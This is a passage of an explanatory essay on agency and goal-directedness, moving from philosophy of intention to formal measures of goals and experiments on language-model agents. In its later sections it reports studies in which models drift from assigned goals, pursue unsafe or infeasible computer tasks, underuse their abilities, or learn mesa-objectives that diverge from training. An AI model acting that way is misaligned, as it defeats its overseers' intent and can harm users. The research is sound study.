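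Winning compares agential goal-directedness with the strong kind only after Section 5.3.3, when discussing Helen Steward. There, Winning says that choice goes beyond strong goal-directedness because it requires preferences about states of affairs represented as such. The learning flap has no such preferences. It doesn't follow that every agent must be strongly goal-directed. Winning says that an agent needs no internal critic to judge how its beliefs and preferences are working, although all existing agents may happen to have one. So a creature with fixed values that never learned from its results could apparently still make choices. If so, agential goal-directedness isn't simply the next grade above the strong kind.

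According to Winning, intentions are to motor commands what beliefs are to sensory detections. Nora intends the can to be on the shelf, and needs no separate intentions to extend her arm, open her hand and close it around the can. A basic skill produces those movements without drawing on her beliefs and preferences. Similarly, someone can intend to cycle down a street without intending each small turn of the handlebars that keeps the bicycle upright.

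An agent therefore contains a central controller, which works with beliefs and intentions, and other controllers that connect it to the senses and the muscles. Grush and Alison Springle describe these other controllers as solving inverse problems. If $p(x)$ is the sensory input that a state of affairs $x$ would cause, and $q(u)$ is the state of affairs that a motor command $u$ would cause, their tasks are

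$$\text{given } s, \text{ find } x \text{ with } p(x) = s; \qquad \text{given } x^*, \text{ find } u \text{ with } q(u) = x^*$$

where $s$ is the actual input and $x^*$ is the intended state. The perceptual problem often has several solutions. When the can appears higher, either the can has moved up or Nora's head has moved down, and her perceptual skills have to decide which. Her central controller then deals with the can's position and leaves the angles of her joints to her motor skills.

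Winning identifies the agent with the whole system, not its central controller. Winning leaves open how preferences form and whether an agent could have several central controllers, treating these as questions about how to implement agency.

### Motor, proximal and distal intentions

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie allows intentions at a level below the one Winning is interested in. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) explains her three levels with the example of somebody who wants a pen. In a similar case, Nora's distal intention might be to clear her desk, which is fairly abstract and belongs to planning. Her proximal intention picks out a particular can in front of her and supplies the parameters for a motor intention, which selects a way of gripping and lifting it. Information also passes upwards. If the can slips,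 she may change her grip, move a different can or reconsider how to clear the desk.

Winning uses "intention" for proximal intentions and treats motor intentions as part of a basic skill. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (2021) describes Pacherie's distinction between several senses of being in control. The sense of motor control mainly registers that something has gone wrong, while the senses of situational and rational control also register what went wrong. This fits Winning's claim that, from the agent's own perspective, the details of a skilled movement can't be controlled during the movement.

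If motor intentions are intentions in the full sense, then an intention doesn't require a choice. Winning accepts that Pacherie's usage is helpful in many contexts. Even so, having motor commands may not be enough for an animal to have intentions. In Pacherie's model, a motor intention normally gets its parameters from a proximal intention. A frog's strike at a fly involves motor commands, but the model doesn't imply that the frog has a proximal intention for them to carry out.

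### Inclination and commitment

Suppose that on Monday Nora learns that a friend will bring a toddler to visit on Thursday, and she decides to clear the cans off her desk on Thursday morning. Winning argues, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, that beliefs and desires of the kind described so far can't account for this intention. If Monday's desire to clear the desk moves her, it is unclear why she doesn't clear it on Monday. She might instead want on Monday to clear it *on Thursday*, but that desire may have faded by then. It would be odd for her to say, "I don't want to do it today, but I did on Monday, so I'm doing it." It makes more sense to say that she decided on Monday.

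A sceptic could reply that Nora's lasting desire to keep the toddler safe leads her to act once Thursday arrives. That is probably true in many cases. Bratman's stronger argument is that future-directed intentions involve a commitment that desires lack. A desire for a milkshake may influence what someone orders for lunch, but they still have to weigh it against their desire to lose weight. If they had decided on a milkshake that morning, they would normally just order one. Bratman calls this the volitional dimension of commitment. Commitment also has a reason-centred dimension, because people don't usually reopen a decision without new considerations, and they treat it as settled in further reasoning. Once Nora has decided to clear the cans on Thursday, she can think about where to put them, and she won't agree to be out all morning.

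Bridewell stresses that such intentions store the results of earlier deliberation and help other people plan. If Nora tells her friend that the desk will be clear, the friend can leave the playpen at home.

This explains why creatures like us need commitments. It doesn't quite show that all planning requires them, because a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, and steady values, could work out the best plan again every morning. People have limited attention and their desires change from day to day, so without commitments they would fail to carry out many of their plans.

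Winning calls states that involve this sort of commitment "committal" and states that don't "inclinational". Nora's original intention to move the can could be inclinational, since she acted as soon as she noticed the danger. Winning thinks non-human animals generally act only on inclinations. So an intention needn't be a commitment, though an intention to do something next Thursday normally has to be. Desires can also be of either kind. For example, someone who has thought it over may want to see a dentist but feel no inclination to go.

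The relevant commitment is internal. If Nora promised her friend that she would clear the desk, she would be making an arrangement with another person, and if she stopped buying lemonade, she would be changing her surroundings. A commitment is also supposed to last when an inclination weakens, so it is more than a strong inclination. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt once tried to explain such cases by a desire about which of one's desires should move one to act. Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it only adds another competitor. He proposed instead that commitments are judgements about what is best. Winning replies that someone can judge it best not to drive after drinking and still settle on a plan to drive to a bar, drink and drive home.

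Winning's own proposal builds on Grush's theory that the brain contains emulators. When Nora lifts the can, her brain sends a copy of the motor command to a circuit that models her arm, which can estimate how the movement will feel before signals from the arm arrive. Winning suggests that other circuits could emulate inclinations. On Thursday morning, they would produce some of the effects that a sudden urge to clear the desk would have had, although she doesn't feel one. A variable weighting would settle how much influence they had compared with her actual inclinations. One simple way to write this is to give each option $i$ a strength

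$$w_i = (1-K)\,d_i + K\,c_i$$

where $d_i$ is the pull of present inclination, $c_i$ is the support from the agent's plans and $K$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the inclinations are 0.8 for reading the paper and 0.1 for clearing the desk, and her plans give 0 to reading and 1 to clearing. She will clear the desk if $K$ is more than about 0.41. Winning's example of a sudden change in the weighting is a hiker who abandons a carefully planned route because a dangerous animal is charging.

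The hypothesis is speculative, and Winning says it is too early to confirm or refute it. Most theories treat emulators as making predictions, whereas a plan prescribes what the agent is to do and need not predict it. Winning gives the example of somebody who buys a lottery ticket intending to win but expecting to lose. Many people would say that the buyer only hopes to win, and Bridewell calls it irrational to intend something without believing that one can guide and monitor the process. A smoker who intends to quit but expects to fail would be a better example.

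### How much to require

Burge sets a much lower threshold for agency than Winning does. For Burge, an animal acts when its behaviour comes from the whole organism's central capacities, or from coordination with them, and not merely from a subsystem. Shivering and coughing are useful but aren't actions, while idly drumming one's fingers can be an action even if it serves no function. Burge also allows that organisms can act without representing anything. *Paramecium*, for example, acts when it turns to eat, but not when proteins pass through its membrane.

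Burge also denies that agency requires control. Somebody may duck an approaching missile even while trying not to. Burge says the ducking is an action guided by perception but isn't under the person's control. The male grouse that copulates with a stuffed grouse likewise acts without being able to monitor or adjust its behavior.

Winning replies that Burge is using "control" in other senses. If it means the ability to prevent behaviour that departs from one's intentions, primitive agency doesn't need it, since some primitive agents may have no intentions. If it means continuous correction towards a target, the grouse shows that primitive agency doesn't need that either. But in Winning's own sense, ducking and copulating both involve control, because a system in the animal selects a response to what the animal perceives. This removes the apparent contradiction but doesn't fully answer Burge.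 He was asking whether the *individual* controls the behaviour, and a controller in Nora making her duck is not the same as Nora controlling whether she ducks.

Burge adds that the notion of control barely applies to the simplest organisms. That seems too pessimistic for control in Winning's sense. Brette (2021), in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, explains that a calcium-based electrical signal triggers Paramecium's backing-away reaction, which touch, chemicals, light and heat can all set off. Biologists can therefore ask which conditions produce which movements, and by what pathway, without deciding whether the cell is an agent.

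Winning mostly does change the subject on agency itself. Winning separates central from peripheral controllers using representations of states of affairs, and accepts that this method is useless for Burge's purposes because single-celled organisms have no such representations. Winning adds that Burge seems more interested in capturing how biologists and others casually use "action". This gives Burge no reason to abandon primitive agency. But Winning is not trying to abolish other uses of the word. Burge also places intention later than the simplest agency, so an organism could be an agent in Burge's sense without having any intentions.

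Sterelny's view is much closer to Winning's, and their disagreement is harder to dismiss as verbal. Sterelny requires an agent to have preferences about states of the world, but doesn't require those preferences to share contents with its beliefs, and even allows that an animal might have preferences and no beliefs. Winning objects that nothing would then distinguish an animal that anticipates changes in the world from one that anticipates only changes in its own control parameters. If Nora's preferences had no systematic connection with what she perceives, it would be unclear why they were about the can and not just about the movements of her arm.

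This objection has force because Sterelny assumes that preferences are about the world, while Winning explains how they could be. But it doesn't show that Winning's explanation is the only possible one. An animal's preferences might be about the world because they reliably affect it, even if its perceptions used a separate code. The pellet experiment gives Winning some support, since the rats had to connect food they had tasted with food they expected, but Winning's claim covers every possible agent, not just rats.

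Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, has a different test for intentional agency: means must be separable from ends, so that an animal can try one way of reaching its end, fail and try another. Hurley argues that an animal can have its own reasons without having concepts for them. Winning agrees about concepts but disagrees with Hurley's view that the space of reasons is the space of action. For Winning, the space of reasons consists of representations of states of affairs that an agent could believe or prefer. Trying different means can't be sufficient by itself, because the learning flap tries six tables to get dry air. Hurley also requires perceptions and intentions to combine in ways that make an action reasonable from the animal's perspective, and it's doubtful that the flap has any intentions to combine.

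Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, puts the boundary between Burge's and Winning's. Kelley holds that action that succeeds by the agent's own standards is movement controlled by the mover. An intention can set the standard of success, but so can a desire or a motor representation, so Kelley doesn't require a choice in Winning's sense. Biological need alone isn't enough, which excludes at least some of Burge's primitive actions. Kelley also avoids calling such action goal-directed. The term suggests a feedback mechanism, which a frog's strike doesn't need, yet it also applies to a sunflower growing towards the sun, which has no psychological states to set a standard of success.

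## Whether a goal can be read off behaviour

The digital thermostat and its cheaper replacement, which stores no set-point, switch the furnace on and off at the same readings. As long as nobody touches the dial, someone watching only the thermometer and the furnace can't tell which thermostat is installed. If storing the number 20 gives a thermostat a goal, watching it in this way can't reveal whether it has one. Anyone who wants to read goals off behaviour must therefore define a goal differently or do more than watch.

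### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do from its circuits and voltages. From the design stance, a householder assumes it will do what thermostats are made to do. From the intentional stance, an observer treats it as if it had beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

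*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Dennett's intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the real nature of the system being predicted. If so, predicting a thermostat's behaviour by treating it as wanting something doesn't show that it wants anything. Others draw a stronger claim from Dennett, that an observer is justified in ascribing a goal to the extent that doing so helps to predict behaviour. Winning rejects accounts that make agency depend on an observer, and so can't accept that having a goal consists only in being usefully described as having one. Dennett's own position was between these, because he also held that the patterns behind successful predictions are real.

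Even as a method of prediction, the stance can be hard to apply, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs away from some cheese may not want cheese, or it may want cheese and think that it is on the other side. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats goals, beliefs and behaviour as a triad. With a dog, people can safely guess the goals, since most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then work out the beliefs from what the dog does. With a large language model (a network trained to predict text, such as those behind chatbots), they are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so many combinations fit what the model does.

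Observers do much better when they know what the possible goals are. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) trained neural networks to classify agents built from language models, using over 1.5 million sequences of behaviour from 36 profiles. The networks identified an agent's motivation with 98 to 100% accuracy, but its belief system (labelled, for example, "lawful neutral" or "chaotic evil") with at most 34% accuracy. So behaviour can carry a great deal of information about goals. But the networks only had to sort agents into profiles listed in advance, and never had to decide whether an agent had a goal at all.

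### Every mapping maximises something

An observer who may ascribe any goal whatever will always find one that fits, just as a modeller could turn a light switch's own mapping into its goal-state. Let $f$ be a fixed mapping and $h$ a complete record of a device's inputs and outputs. Now define a utility function, which assigns a number to each record according to how desirable it is:

$$U_f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every output in } h \text{ is the one that } f \text{ gives} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

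The triviality problem is that any device that works by $f$ achieves the maximum. For example, the attic flap that opens in frost and heat perfectly achieves the goal of opening in frost and heat, and a stone perfectly achieves the goal of lying still.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it to criticise a common argument that a capable AI system must pursue goals. The argument relies on theorems showing that an agent whose preferences are free of certain faults acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One such fault is preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they had at the start, and a capable system would presumably avoid such losses. Shah objected that the theorems don't restrict what the utility function may reward. If it may reward the actions themselves, then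 a robot that only twitched would also be maximising utility.

The objection does not refute the theorems. It shows that we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it maximises some utility function. A more specific claim, such as "this system maximises the dryness of the attic", is worth testing because it could be false.

### Scoring a system against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on the stronger reading of Dennett. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side.

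A mouse could want cheese and still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it is fully competent. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of these policies best predicts the actual one:

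$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}} \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under test, $U$ is the utility function, and $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$ is the set of model policies. For each decision $D$, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

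Suppose there are two actions and only one earns a reward. The model policies then choose the rewarded action with some probability $q$. If the system actually chooses it with probability $p$, the best prediction is $q = p$, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For a system that chooses the rewarded action 90% of the time, this is $0.693 - 0.095 - 0.230 \approx 0.37$ nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms).

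| How often the system chooses the rewarded action | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% (at random) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| Never | 0.69 |

One can read the score as an amount of evidence. If an observer sees ten choices and nine earn the reward, that record is about 40 times ($e^{10 \times 0.37}$) as probable under a 90% success rate as under coin-tossing. Longer tasks offer more evidence, so their scores can be higher, up to 6.9 for ten such decisions, and scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable.

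The bottom rows of the table show that a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because it is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention giving worse-than-random behaviour a negative sign, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. Without the sign, a thermostat wired backwards could score as well as one wired correctly.

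### Full marks for a lookup table

The measure can give the maximum score to a device that has no goal, such as the attic flap. If the utility function may depend on both the weather and the flap's setting, each of the eight possible tables has a utility function that fits it, and each table then scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, and that scoring a language model against the text it produces would therefore be uninformative.

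Their remedy is to let the observer restrict the variables that a goal may involve. Suppose that only the dryness of the attic counts and that the three kinds of weather are equally common. Suppose also that the attic stays dry when the flap is open in mild weather or shut in cold and hot weather, and gets damp otherwise. The original table always keeps the attic dry and scores 0.69. The six tables that are right in one or two of the three kinds of weather score only about 0.06. The perverse table is always wrong, so it also scores 0.69, or −0.69 with the sign added.

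The restriction therefore removes most of the spurious goals, but the original chip still gets the maximum score. The chip is a three-row table and is neither weakly nor strongly goal-directed in Winning's sense. It scores highly because its designer chose rows that suit the attic. The measure compares the hypothesis that the chip has a goal only with random behaviour, not with the hypothesis that someone designed a good table.

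The light switch's score depends even more on the choice of variables. If people want light half the time, the switch scores 0 when a goal may mention only whether the lamp is lit, and 0.69 when a goal may also mention the switch's position. The second choice is defensible, because MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables when a system takes instructions.

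Another remedy they mention is to penalise complicated utility functions. This would probably favour "keep the attic dry" over a list of what to do in each kind of weather. It would not lower the score of the original chip, whose behaviour fits the simple goal perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on policies whose goals they knew. In a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, an agent has to reach a goal while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well at an easier task. But when their program searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the best-fitting goal included only those and was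 narrower than the goal used to calculate the policy.

Means and ends are hard to separate for a similar reason. Write $\mathrm{MEG}_T$ for the highest score that a system can get from any utility function over the variables $T$. If the decisions $D$ are statistically independent of $T$ once the variables $S$ are known, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

Suppose the humidity alone determines whether the attic's timbers rot. A chip would then appear at least as strongly directed at the humidity as at the timbers, even if its designer cared only about the timbers. To find out which it was directed at, someone would have to break the connection, for instance by treating the timbers with preservative, and see whether the chip behaved differently.

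Scores can also change when the surroundings do. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical bounds on how well behavioural data can predict what an agent will do in surroundings where nobody has observed it. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. A lookup table need not contain such a model, so their bounds can't be used to show that it has beliefs or goals.

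### What an observer may say about any good regulator

In a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. The claim would matter here because a device that must contain a model of its surroundings seems much more like an agent than a lookup table does. But their theorem covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and researchers have since built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model.

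Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator, using a different notion of a model. They call a system a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it keeps itself and its surroundings within a "good set" of states that an observer has specified. Digital thermostats qualify under this definition, which differs from Winning's sense of "regulator". An observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating them sensibly in response to its sensor, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, its goal remains satisfied.

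A small thermostat shows how this works. It has two internal states, "heat" and "rest". In each time step the room warms by 1 °C if the thermostat is in "heat" and cools by 1 °C if it is in "rest". The thermostat then reads the temperature. At 19 °C it goes into "heat", at 21 °C it goes into "rest", and at 20 °C it stays as it was. If it starts in "heat" at 19 °C, it runs through the following cycle forever:

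$$(\text{heat}, 19) \to (\text{heat}, 20) \to (\text{rest}, 21) \to (\text{rest}, 20) \to (\text{heat}, 19)$$

Call these four combinations $R$. Let the good set $G$ contain every combination in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C. For each internal state $x$, Virgo and colleagues define the beliefs $\psi(x)$ and the goal $\phi(x)$ as sets of room temperatures $y$:

$$\psi(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in R\}, \qquad \phi(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in G\}$$

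In "heat" the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and in "rest" that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 °C and ran the furnace would expect it to be at 20 or 21 °C, and if they then read 21 °C, they would know that it was at 21 °C. After the same reading, the thermostat goes into "rest" and believes only that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues permit this loss of information because they allow an agent to forget. In both states, everything the thermostat believes possible satisfies its goal, since $\psi(x)$ lies within $\phi(x)$.

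The mathematics is correct, but the theorem assumes the goal. An observer who cared only about the pipes could let $G$ contain every temperature above freezing. The same cycle also lies within that set, so the theorem still applies, but the thermostat's goal is now to keep the pipes from freezing. If $G$ contained every possible state, anything would be a good regulator.

Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer imposes the good set on the system, and that a different observer might attribute different norms and beliefs to it. They apply the theorem even to a doorstop, which has one state and does nothing. An observer may interpret it as permanently believing that all is well. They call such an interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes to reflect what the clues have revealed. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.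 But they insist that the patterns in a system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real, and that these limit how an observer can interpret the system. The small thermostat, for example, does not keep the room at 25 °C, so it is not a good regulator of that temperature however an observer describes it.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They base this on a series of problem cases, some much more damaging than others.

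In one example, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as a mouse moving at random. MEG is 0 here because the mouse can't affect whether it gets any cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it only means that an empty grid is a poor test of whether a mouse likes cheese, and the experimenter can add some.

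They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general, or cheese now rather than later. Experiments can separate many of these goals. Dickinson and Balleine found out what rats were pressing a lever for by making the food pellets unattractive. But however many substitutions an experimenter tries, a still more specific goal will fit all the results. This limits what behaviour can show, but scientists with finite data ordinarily face such a limit, and it doesn't imply that there is nothing to discover.

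In another case, two mice respond to each other's decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' kind of causal model can't represent this without loops, and the methods that can represent it need exponentially growing amounts of computation. However, a quantity can be objective even if calculating it takes too much computation to be practical. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence that the phenomenon is absent.

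The dependence on a framework is the strongest part of their case, and the attic flap supports it. The flap's score depends on which variables a goal may include, but once someone has specified them, anyone who calculates the score will get 0.69. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a police officer can still measure it objectively. The comparison fails in one respect. Nobody asks which frame of reference a car regards as its own, but people who ask about a system's goal often want to know which framework the system regards as its own, and they can't learn that from behaviour alone.

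So their argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, namely that no number calculated from behaviour alone measures how goal-directed something is independently of how an observer frames the question. Winning's two grades avoid this problem, at least in principle, because they concern how a system is organised. For example, whether one controller in a missile adjusts another depends on the missile's wiring.

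Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that the measures are useful in suitable settings. They would prefer researchers to simulate many interacting agents and look for features such as persistence instead of trying to detect goals. But to look for persistence, researchers would still have to specify what the agents are persisting in.

### Looking for the goal inside

Opening the case would show immediately which thermostat was on the wall. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that inspecting a neural network might similarly reveal which variables it is directed at, and that the finding would still hold in new surroundings, though in 2024 they thought such methods were still at an early stage.

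Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be detected from a system's internals either. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a detector trained on one may miss the goal in another. A learned policy might also steer effectively without internal search, which Demski's term "mesa-controller" explicitly covers. And a goal may be partly outside the system, as with a mouse that reliably finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

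They support their doubts with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the networks don't encode their tasks, because an experimenter could probably tell the two groups apart by running each network on both tasks and seeing where it did well. The information must therefore be in the weights in some form, even though the classifier couldn't extract it. The result is also little evidence against methods that examine a network's activations, the values it computes as it runs.

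Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined activations. They had one language model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. The prompt showed the whole grid. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change how well the model did, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

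Some of its behaviour was harder to interpret. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. An observer could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned an association in training, since keys usually lead to progress in games. Both explanations could be true, because such an association could have given the model that goal.

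They then trained a second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal close to its true position, within two squares on average even on the largest grids. This gave them a way to deal with the trade-off between beliefs and goals. When the model made a wrong move on the real grid, they could check whether the move would have been right on the grid the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right on the recovered grid.

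That result suggests many errors came from a poor map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But the figure needs a baseline, because on an open grid two of the four moves usually lead closer to any given square, so a mistaken move will often be right for some other goal position by chance. The model's moves fitted even better when Arghal and colleagues allowed the probe several guesses at each position, but chance would also produce part of that improvement.

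Finding information in a system also doesn't show that the system uses it. The digits on the attic chip's display carry information about the temperature too, but they don't move the flap. Arghal and colleagues replaced a model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing single layers at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect, so they regard the causal link between the map and the moves as unproven. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tests for such a link by checking whether the text a model produces after an intervention agrees with the sub-goal the experimenters were aiming for.

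### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took up a different question. They start from a goal stated in the prompt, and ask how far a model uses the abilities it has in order to achieve it. A model that tries hard and fails for lack of skill should get a high score, and one that could do better but doesn't bother should get a low one. Their definition is

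$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is how well the model does, $R_{\pi_0}$ is how well random choices do, and the maximum is over policies with the same relevant capabilities $c$ as the model.

They used a simulated world of toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm, but it averages only 16 cm. Its score is $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$.

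To estimate a model's capability, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. Other tasks required a model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers while 20% of its actions went wrong and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks.

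Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their scores were not significantly below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which is more than any block's true height.

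The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that they were measuring a stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

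A system's score does not show whether it has a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that scores low because it skimps on measurements could be pursuing brevity. The attic chip has no unused abilities, so it presumably gets a perfect 1 if its table does better than chance, but that would not show that it has a goal.

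Later experiments have tested newer models, mostly for whether they stick to a goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions. They measured drift from the assigned goal by

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

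where the $B$ terms are the amounts invested at time $t$ in stocks that serve the assigned goal, in stocks that serve the competing one, and in total. (Here $GD$ stands for drift, so 0 is the best score.) A fully invested fund with a quarter of its money in the wrong stocks scores 0.25.

Over 30 steps, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other recent models showed almost no drift, while an older model, GPT-4o-mini, did drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from maximising profit. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and another model, Qwen3-235B, continued in that direction, and only GPT-5.1 and its smaller relative GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. An observer who had seen only the first experiment would have concluded that all these models were firmly committed to profit,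 but for some of them that steadiness evidently depended on what was already in the record they were given.

GPT-5-mini stuck to the goal perfectly only when told explicitly that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve that goal. With a vaguer prompt, its apparent drift may have come from reading the task differently. So even though the experimenters had written the goal themselves, either a different goal or a different belief about the task could again explain the behaviour.

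Persistence can also be excessive. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models worked on one goal at a time and could switch when another became more attractive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. Measured by runs completed without wavering, it was more committed than the human participants, but a system that just continued whatever it was doing would look the same. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that models operating a computer showed "blind goal-directedness", the pursuit of a task regardless of whether it was feasible, safe or sensible, in 80.8% of cases on average. The lowest rates were 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63.3% for Claude Opus 4. This is compatible with Everitt and colleagues' finding that models often fail to apply themselves, since a model can be careless both about measuring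 blocks and about whether it should be carrying out a task.

All of these experiments gave the models a goal or a choice of goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) looked for goals that nobody had assigned, by testing whether models would act to obtain what they appeared to prefer. It reports a consistent gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though it left out the latest frontier models because of cost. The gap makes it harder to infer a model's goals from the preferences it expresses. It doesn't show that the models have no goals of their own, because they might pursue preferences the study didn't measure, or pursue them only in situations it didn't test.

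## Controllers, goals and intentions in artificial systems

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers also disagree about whether a system must contain a goal to matter for safety, or only needs to effectively steer events in some direction.

### Optimizers and controllers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly by an objective it explicitly represents. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters. The trained network may or may not be one. If it is, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

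A mesa-objective can differ from the objective used in training. Suppose a network learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red, and the training algorithm rewards it for reaching a door. The network earns the same rewards whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to the doors or to the red objects. Getting the mesa-objective to match the training objective is called the inner alignment problem.

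By this definition, behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a shape that would do this. Hubinger and colleagues treat most organisms similarly. They say a plant isn't trying to achieve anything and only follows heuristics that evolution selected.

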